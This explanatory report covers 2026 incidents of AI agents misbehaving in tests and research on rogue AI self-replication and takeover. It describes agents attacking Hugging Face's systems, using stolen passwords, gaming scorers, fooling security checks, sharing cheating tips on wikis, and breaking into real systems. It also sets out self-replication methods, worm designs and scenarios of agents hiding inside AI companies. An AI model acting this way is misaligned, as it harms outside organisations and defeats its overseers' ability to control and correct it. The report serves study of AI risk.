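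Some of the agents at OpenAI made sacrifices for the group, unlike the agents in Vaid's experiments, which copied one another's cheating without giving anything up. To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed agents to try things that could ruin their own results, and coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run early until others urged it on. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

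Like several others that volunteered, that agent thought it had little to lose because it believed it had already disqualified itself by seeing a flag it had not earned. The agent that came up with one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt when it judged the risk to its score too high. Agents also helped when they could expect nothing in return. They shared discoveries freely, passed on their notes as their runs ended, and seldom tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

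OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of cooperating came from training in which it lets some agents delegate work to one another. This could explain why the agents helped, but the project itself came from other agents. In one case, an agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission, though no person with authority over the test had given it.

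### Did they know it was wrong?

Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and often found such signs. They found no agent that had decided the hack was part of its exercise. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. A few agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left. One agent that had gained the power to delete Hugging Face's servers chose not to, but it kept using stolen passwords. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the email as manipulation, even though the group was already inside the company's systems, and the first agent obeyed.

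A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Several treated the message board as the authority to report to.

The agents also said very little about hiding from people. They thought a lot about how to deceive the scorer and get past automatic security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. The schemers in the classic takeover arguments, by contrast, hide their intentions from their overseers. But fooling automatic checks still makes it harder for people to find out what happened, whatever the agents' reasons.

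### How much could the investigators see?

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. This scope left out the earlier misbehaviour in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. These last three questions bear most directly on whether the agents had goals that would carry over to new tasks.

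OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment, and they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed except where they noted otherwise. But they could not run the research model behind most of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run such a model and search its training data.

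The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They also could not rule out that it had lied to them.

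These limits affect some findings much more than others. The message count comes from a copy of the message board that OpenAI estimates holds at least 95% of what the agents exchanged through the package store. The percentages for motives come from one AI system's reading of what other AI systems wrote, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. The main point about motive does not depend on those percentages, because the agents' messages and assignments also show days of work on the scorer.

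### A wiki and a health portal

Like the group that attacked Hugging Face, a second group of agents found a way to communicate. In September four researchers described how these agents, which were OpenAI's, had used public wikis as message boards. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, writes that the agents were working on a test of web research and exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), their tasks were timed, and they were supposed to be able to read web pages but not change them. In May they discovered that they could write to DSEWiki, a little-known German programming site, and they kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages.

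Fortune put the number of edits at more than 15,000 and reported that the agents shared tips on how to cheat in their tests. OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment but did not say when it had learned of it. Soon afterwards, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported agent activity on other sites. The researchers thought these agents were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Most of what volunteers found later is weaker evidence. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes these finds as mostly small and unconfirmed, and nobody has traced them to a company.

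The wiki agents used forbidden means to do better on an assigned test, and their exchange of cheating tips suggests that they too were after the score. Posting continued after the deletions began. The agents may have been resisting the administrator, or new agents may have kept arriving and following the example of the remaining pages. We can't tell which without the agents' reasoning, but the wiki's owner had the same pages to clear up either way.

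In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. It was carrying out a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The government did not learn of the intrusion until September, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes government emails and texts that show further delays after that.

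Based on public information, the Medicare case fits the mildest sense of an independent goal, in which an AI pursues an assigned task by forbidden means. A single agent was looking for health statistics in a place that holds them, so no hidden aim is needed to explain its behavior. The case also shows that such incidents can happen outside hacking exercises. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to break into something, though not that company, while the agent in Australia was doing research.

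### When a model talks itself into believing in a simulation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. The company found a fourth in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

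In all four cases, Claude was doing a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, so it did not have to break out of anything. The instructions also did not list which systems were off limits.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 machines and broke into one company's website, but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 case the most worrying. That model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.

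To publish the package, Claude needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried to use other people's payment details and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, then found an email provider that did not require one. Claude had no interest in money itself and looked for it only because the task seemed to require it. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

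In July Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Two months later the company withdrew that judgement. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

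The company reached this view by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed single pieces of evidence from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy in the middle of the exercise. The evidence was therefore good enough to identify a real system, but the task seems to have affected how the model interpreted it.

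Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It calls a second fault recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep going when the task may cause harm. Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way. It knew its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

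In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so the figures may be weak evidence of what those models would do on the real internet. More troublingly, one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's arguments.

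Each run involved one copy of Claude working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. The cases fit the pattern of an AI using forbidden means to pursue an assigned goal. However, Mythos 5 kept misreading the evidence in the direction that let it continue, whereas accidental errors should go in both directions. That looks like a disposition from training, but Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common over the training runs it examined, and it could not identify a single cause.

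The break-in attempts at the UK's AI Security Institute are harder to explain as a mistake about the surroundings, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. The institute counted 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American notes that some of the instructions contained errors, but also that agents sometimes overstepped when they could have completed the task as intended, so impossible exercises cannot fully explain the year's incidents.

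Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. On its own, an intrusion during a test is evidence only that a model used forbidden means, not that it had independent goals.

### How often does this happen?

METR had been collecting cases before the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, not counting tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to conceal something, and in 5 the concealment could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine checks could have caught every case.

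The 44 cases cannot be used to calculate how often such incidents happen. METR chose 18 of them as the most interesting from its own tests, in which it found more than 100 successful cheats. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, and that number reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. Companies may also have missed worse incidents or not disclosed them. The list does show that agents were overstepping their instructions months before July, at several companies and often in real use.

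The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, rated the severity of the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). It put them at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (the means of controlling an AI system have fundamentally failed). Cases reach Level 2 when they spread from a test to real systems and several warning signs indicate the same problem. The warning sign these cases shared was that agents acquired resources without permission.

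The rating measures only how far the agents got. On their motives, IST says they seem to have focused on completing a task, or on appearing to complete it, rather than on any broader goal. Agents may overstep even when little is at stake. In a smaller case that IST also mentions, an OpenAI model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could also post them on a public website for programmers.

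### Did the agents go rogue?

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what they were trained to do in lax sandboxes. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, calls the Hugging Face case negligence. Much of OpenAI's account supports these criticisms. The company gave its agents exercises that many of them could not complete, and a shared service with a route to the internet. It left out the safeguards that protect its customers, and it did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

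OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make the research model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A model determined to commit sabotage would be harder to dissuade, so the result suggests that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on conditions that OpenAI controlled.

Others see a group that formed an aim nobody had set and pursued it against an outside institution. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as several AI "civilizations". Critics replied that such language makes software sound human and draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility, and Fortune partly agreed. "Civilization" is too grand a word for a few days of messages about a test. The agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

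But they did act as a group. They divided the work, recruited volunteers, and took over jobs when the agent in charge went silent. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not agreed to it.

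The two readings are compatible, because OpenAI's negligence does not show what the agents were pursuing. Misra also concedes a good deal with that phrase. OpenAI found that training reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and scoring code, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. An objective that training rewarded but nobody intended is one kind of independent goal. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the exercises, but that description leaves out the many agents that had given up on solving them.

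When the break-in first became public, the agents could equally well have been carrying out an assigned task by forbidden means. Later evidence favours the explanation that they were pursuing an objective learned in training, at least for the agents that kept studying the scorer after they had their flags. That explanation fits less well for the agents that risked their own scores. They had adopted the group's project as their own, and neither a user's instructions nor a faulty reward fully explains how they acquired this unassigned goal.

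No individual agent is known to have had a lasting aim. Each worked on one exercise, most stopped when their runs ended, and nothing suggests that they would have attacked Hugging Face if they had been given a different task. The project outlasted the agents because they left written records. The first agent left its notes to a successor, and after 13 July a new set of agents found the message board and adopted their predecessors' conventions. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store in early July, it wiped the agents' earlier messages, but new agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the tests restarting.

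## Could AI agents survive and spread without their makers?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could shut them down once it noticed them. A lasting conflict requires agents that keep running after their makers want them stopped. They could do so by running where nobody can reach them, or by setting up new copies faster than people remove the old ones.

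*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces this concern to METR, which in 2024 described "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat. At that time, no model could complete every step. Several research groups have since measured how much of the process AI models can complete.

### What survival requires

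To survive without its makers, an AI agent would need a copy of the parameters of the model it runs on, and computing power, which it would have to buy or steal. It would also have to get a copy working on a new machine and keep it working while people tried to remove it. Black, Stickland and colleagues turned a very similar list into RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published in 2025. They tested five leading models on the tasks in a sandbox with simulated payment companies and cloud providers. They concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the steps involved and were improving quickly.

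Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the best results, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. UK AISI, the British institute that ran the tests, says a model that fails at some of these tasks probably can't replicate. Success at all of them would not prove that it can, because an agent also has to carry out the steps in sequence without making a mistake that ruins the rest.

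An agent that runs on an open-weight model can meet the first requirement by downloading the model, if it has an internet connection, but one that runs on a closed model would have to copy the parameters out of its developer's systems or find a substitute.

### From one machine to the next

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a server, install a model there with the software that turns it into an agent, and get the copy running. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it agreed to try. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs it attempted and refused the task in another 77.

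Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Neither model had access to its own parameters, so both installed the larger Qwen model instead. These figures therefore measure how well a strong model can spread a weaker one.

Breaking into the server was easier than getting a copy working. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, got a copy working in 29 of 36.

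The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, gave it one prompt and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, but one chain doesn't show how often this would happen. The researchers tested later links more systematically with the larger Qwen model, which succeeded in 9% of runs at the second link and 6% at the third.

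All the servers were easy targets, with one simple flaw each and no defences. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack, and every server had the right hardware. AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and few servers on the internet have suitable ones. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding such servers and breaking into them.

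*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial way around the shortage of GPUs. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Ordinary worms rely on a fixed set of flaws, so repairing those flaws stops them. Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each target machine. Copies on machines without a GPU send their queries to a model on a machine that has one, so a few powerful machines can serve many weak ones.

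Researchers released a worm driven by an AI model 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62% of the network. Only 44% of its break-in attempts worked, but other copies tried again where one had failed. Three extra machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Using published descriptions of those flaws, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

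These results came from favourable conditions. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none ran security software. The model made too many mistakes when it tried to install copies unaided, so the researchers gave it special tools to do this. In the main runs, they also ran the worm's model on a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

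Both of these experiments depended on expensive processors somewhere in the network. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) studied whether household devices would be enough. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the Anthropic researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, and the model ran, though slowly. In a separate test on a simulated network of eight devices, the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the sequence.

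The researchers therefore had one model that could run on cheap boxes and a bigger one that could spread, but none that could do both. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the devices required no password and that the researchers had instructed the models to spread. The lack of passwords is a good reason to doubt that the models would succeed as often on real devices, even badly secured ones.

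His second point applies to all three experiments, which measured agents' ability to spread but not whether they would choose to. Air and colleagues summarise some evidence on this from other tests. In one controlled study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and it then copied out its own parameters in 35–80% of trials. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. But the British institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as models' measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

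A person could supply the missing motive by deliberately releasing a worm with an assigned goal. The worm could then become a lasting problem without any goal of its own. If its creator could not recall it, or went to prison, the copies would keep following their last instructions.

### When would a population grow?

A population of agents lasts only if it adds copies at least as fast as it loses them. Suppose a copy earns $60 a day and costs $40 a day to run, which is within the $1–2 an hour that Air and colleagues give for renting the single GPU their smaller models needed. The copy saves $20 a day. If setting up another copy costs $500, 100 copies can pay for four new ones every day, so the population grows by 4% a day before losses. If people find and remove 2% of the copies each day, the population still grows by 2% a day and doubles in about five weeks.

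If income falls to $48, each copy saves only $8 a day. The population adds 1.6% a day but loses 2%, so it slowly dies out. The savings of a single copy lead to the same result. With a 2% daily chance of removal, a copy lasts 50 days on average. At $60 a day it saves $1,000 in that time, enough for two successors, but at $48 it saves $400, which is not enough for one.

In general, the population grows when

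(income − running cost) / cost of a new copy > daily chance of removal

With the other figures as above, the break-even income is $50 a day. Changes in any of the four numbers can push the population over the line in either direction:

| Income per day | Running cost per day | Removed per day | New copies per day | Net growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | 2% | 4% | +2% |
| $48 | $40 | 2% | 1.6% | −0.4% |
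| $48 | $28 | 2% | 4% | +2% |
| $60 | $40 | 5% | 4% | −1% |
| $30 | $20 | 2% | 2% | 0% |

A population that crosses this threshold wouldn't grow for ever. At 2% a day, 1,000 copies would become about 1.4 million within a year and would need to find more than $80 million worth of work every day. Long before then, they would be competing with one another for customers, which would drive down their income. None of the three experiments tested whether an agent could earn money at all.

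A worm avoids these costs by stealing its computing power, so its growth depends on how fast it finds new victims. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm built on small models to double within days. If it doubled every four days before losses, people would have to remove about a sixth of the copies every day to stop it from growing. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by the security company Mandiant that half of intrusions into companies go unnoticed for ten days or more. At that pace, people would remove about 7% of the copies a day, and the worm would keep growing.

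But steady doubling requires a steady supply of vulnerable machines. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, the number of infected machines grew at a roughly constant rate, then levelled off as the easy targets ran out. Their network was too small to show what a worm would do on the open internet, which has far more machines, most of them harder to enter.

### Strength in numbers

If each copy succeeds or fails alone, as assumed so far, a population of 10 copies grows at the same percentage rate as one of 10,000. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, and probably achieved more than one agent could have. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adds cooperation to a simple model of population growth.

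Let *N* be the number of agents and τ the average length of one attempt to add more. When agents work separately, each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ agents on average. Over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members, because people shut them down or their budgets run out. The population then changes at the rate

*N*(κ*q* − μ) / τ

A population of AI agents grows if *q*, the share of attempts that succeed, is greater than μ/κ, and shrinks if *q* is smaller. Here κ is the average number of agents each success adds, and μ is the fraction of the population lost in the time each agent takes to make one attempt. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, more than 20% of attempts must succeed for the population to grow. This threshold doesn't depend on the population's size.

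In the second version of the model, all the agents join in one attempt. If it succeeds, each of them can add new agents, so the gain is still proportional to *N*. The difference is that the chance of success, *p*(*N*), now rises with the size of the group:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)⁻ᵝ

Here *p*₀ is the measured success rate of a group of *N*₀ agents, and β describes how much extra members help. Crawley and Tanaka derive the formula by treating a break-in as a search through branching possibilities, which a larger group can divide among its members.

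Suppose researchers test 16 agents and find that they succeed 10% of the time, when they need 20% to break even. A population of 16 would shrink, so the model could look safe even if a larger population would grow. If β is 0.035, each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%, so after nearly five doublings, at about 463 agents, the group succeeds 20% of the time. Any larger population would grow, although no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

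The threshold depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. Doubling β to 0.07 would lower the threshold from 463 agents to about 86, and halving it would raise the threshold to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a way to think about the problem and do not claim that any real population is near takeoff. They also point out that most of this range is untested. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

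Two of the model's assumptions favour takeoff. In the model, every agent benefits from a joint success, as if one stolen password opened enough machines for all of them, and the loss rate stays the same however large the group becomes. Big groups are easier to notice, and the agents at OpenAI attracted attention when they crashed the package store. Crawley and Tanaka accept that the loss rate may rise with size, and if it rose fast enough there would be no threshold.

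In the model, any agent that joins the group also counts as an addition, whoever launched it. By that measure, the group that attacked Hugging Face grew from one agent to hundreds within days without any self-replication, because OpenAI kept supplying agents and they were recruited through the message board. A company that runs thousands of agents on shared systems could therefore host a growing population before any of its agents can survive elsewhere.

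### Would selection favour conflict?

The usual argument for instrumental convergence assumes that agents recognise what would help them achieve their goals. Natural selection could produce similar behaviour without that understanding. If some copies of an agent acquire more computing power than others, or are harder to remove, they will leave more copies, and their behaviour will become more common whatever their makers built them for. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument in 2023.

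A small difference in how well agents avoid removal would be enough for one group to outgrow the rest. Suppose half of a population of agents grows by 2% a day and the other half, which is slightly better at avoiding removal, grows by 3%. After a year, the faster-growing group would make up about 97% of the population. This would happen even if none of the agents valued survival, just as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without wanting to.

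AI agents can evolve by natural selection only if they reproduce, differ from one another in ways that their copies inherit, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether language models can meet these conditions. The simplest way for a model to reproduce is to copy the file that contains its parameters, but the copy is exact, so there is no variation for selection to act on.

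Hintze therefore tried other methods, first with tiny models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. In one experiment, each model wrote out a program that trained its offspring, and occasional errors in the writing served as mutations. A population of 100 began with an ancestor that copied itself correctly 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations, the rate had risen to 92%. A similar lineage took 107 steps to evolve a perfect solution to a simple game of catching falling blocks.

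Mutating the parameters directly worked much worse. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and all improved only slightly at the game before stalling. At the highest rate, most populations died out because the mutations broke their ability to copy themselves. Twelve others survived by disabling the line of code that caused mutations, so every copy was exact and they stopped evolving. This happened because selection favours accurate copying, and a program, unlike an animal, can reduce its mutation rate to zero.

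Hintze then had a real language model with 600 million parameters, one of the smallest available, train a child model on text it had generated. The child learned to pass on the copying program, but on standard tests its margin above chance was only about a third of its parent's. Training it took two or three days on one processor. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on a consumer graphics card. He concludes that large, capable models are not evolving this way today.

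This is a strong objection to the idea that the parameters of escaped models would evolve as genes do. But an agent also has instructions, notes and tools, which can change while its parameters stay the same. Nolan reports that in the Anthropic experiments, small models completed the setup task 45% of the time at first, and up to 84% once they had notes from earlier copies. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past local security controls. If a copy passes on such changes and they help it spread, selection can act on them, and making these changes costs far less than training a new model.

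Selection also acts on the differences between models that people release. Someone who tries ten open-weight models in a worm and keeps the one that spreads best is selecting for spread, as a breeder would. But agents that spread faster won't necessarily come into open conflict with people. If people mainly remove agents that do visible damage, the survivors will tend to be agents that do little damage or hide it well. If customers pay agents for useful work and can tell good work from bad, selection will favour useful agents. Selection is therefore a reason to expect populations of agents that are hard to get rid of, but how hostile they would be depends on what leads people to remove a copy.

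### Can independent agents afford to exist?

Size is the main practical obstacle to self-replication for the strongest models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a cybersecurity expert named Watkins, who considers it infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate itself because it needs too many resources. Copying hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would also create a lot of suspicious traffic.

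A rough calculation supports him. According to Nolan, some of the most advanced models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would fill about 63 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, running one copy would cost between $3,800 and $6,000 a day. The copy would have to earn that much each day before it could save towards a second one, or else steal a small data centre without the owner noticing.

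The objection is much weaker for small models, which are improving fast. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in the Palisade experiments, but its successor of the same size did in 13% of runs. The 27-billion-parameter model that spread across three continents needs only one GPU and could fit on a consumer graphics card.

A strong model could also use a small one as a substitute, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it installed Qwen. It would lose most of its ability in order to survive. The smaller model would receive the same instructions but have different parameters, so any objective the strong model had acquired in training would be lost unless it wrote the objective down. An agent that wanted its goal to survive might accept this if it trusted the smaller model to carry out what it wrote.

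The other difficulty is competition. A customer who needs a report written can buy it from an independent agent or from a company that runs the same model, or a better one, on computers it bought in bulk. The company also has a bank account and a reputation, and customers can sue it. It can charge less than $50 a day and still make a profit, while the agent in the earlier example would shrink at that price.

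Cheaper computing may not help independent agents, because it also helps their competitors. If running costs fell from $40 to $20 a day and competition cut the agent's income from $60 to $30, the population would stop growing, as the last row of the table shows. An agent gains from cheaper computing only if its income falls by less than its costs do.

Agents could escape some of this competition by doing work that legitimate companies refuse, such as fraud and extortion. But human criminals can use the same models for this work, and they have the same advantages as legitimate companies over an agent that has to hide from everyone. The economic objection therefore makes it unlikely that independent agents would dominate a market, though it doesn't rule out a smaller number of them supporting themselves on work that others leave.

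Profitability matters least for worms, because they run on stolen machines. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, suggests that such agents may find ecological niches and live off infrastructure beyond human control. But stolen machines still have owners. A model that keeps a company's GPUs busy all day slows down the owner's work and raises the electricity bill, so the best hosts for a worm are also the ones whose owners are most likely to investigate. Television boxes and smart ovens get much less attention, but in Anthropic's tests, no model small enough to run on them could yet spread by itself.

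## How much harm could such agents do, and could people stop them?

AI agents could do serious damage without surviving for years. Two forecasts from the weeks after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack describe what agents might be able to do within about a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that a group of agents could take over the internet. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, expects that agents will soon be able to hide inside the company that built them.

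### Spreading across the internet

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. Writing in September 2026, Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, so from around March 2027, a group of such agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of machines an attacker controls without their owners' permission. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

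The forecast assumes that AI will keep improving at the faster pace that Amodei says began in the summer, because AI now helps to build its successors, and that alignment and security won't improve enough to make up for this. Amodei doesn't show how he calculated the dates or the cost, and he is making a case for slower development. He is warning about where current trends could lead, and he doesn't estimate how likely a takeover is.

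An attacker can disrupt the internet without controlling most of it. In October 2016 the Mirai botnet, made up mainly of cameras and other household devices with factory-set passwords, flooded the servers of Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites were hard to reach for much of the day.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil thinks AI could take down the internet but doubts that it will wipe out humanity. *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (O'Neil, 2026) describes extinction scenarios as starting when people hand control of money, power grids or weapons to agents that work smoothly until they turn on us. Real agents make mistakes all the time, which is a good objection to scenarios that depend on long plans. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step plan only about 37% of the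 time. But spreading doesn't require a long plan. Most break-in attempts by Guan and colleagues' worm failed, and it still took over most of its test network because other copies tried again.

*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who thinks even an internet takeover is unlikely any time soon because the best models need massive data centres. He would worry more if there were evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems. Experiments earlier in 2026 provided some evidence of this, but only for smaller models and easy targets. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, told Ortutay that an agent could get around the hardware problem by renting computers from a cloud provider. The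 agent's developer could then no longer switch it off, but the cloud provider still could.

### Hiding inside an AI company

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) expects that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company. She also wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". Her six-month forecast covers only agents' ability to take the first step, setting up such a deployment. She did not predict that they would take it or that a takeover would follow by then, although some readers took her to mean that a takeover was six months away.

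In the sequence she considers plausible, the hidden agents would first weaken the systems meant to find them. As the company built more capable models, the agents would recruit them into the group, and the company would give these models more and more of its work. The group could end up controlling the company and the development of future AI, at a time when governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems.

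Agents inside an AI company wouldn't need to find suitable hardware or smuggle out their model's parameters. At a company with 100,000 GPUs, even a model that fills 63 of them would take up less than 0.1% of the total, so somebody checking total usage could easily miss it.

On the other hand, the company owns every machine involved, so its staff can shut them all down and rebuild the software from clean copies if they find out in time. In July 2026, agents had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before a security alert exposed them. A human investigator would read the agents' transcripts, and Cotra reports that about 7% of those she examined contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another.

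Staying hidden for months would also require a more lasting aim than anyone has found in these agents. Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to be secretive or to plan far ahead, but she thinks another jump of the same size in ambition and cooperation could give agents a motive to hide. Her forecast of what agents will be able to do is therefore better supported than any forecast of whether they would do it.

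### The CrowdStrike outage as a yardstick

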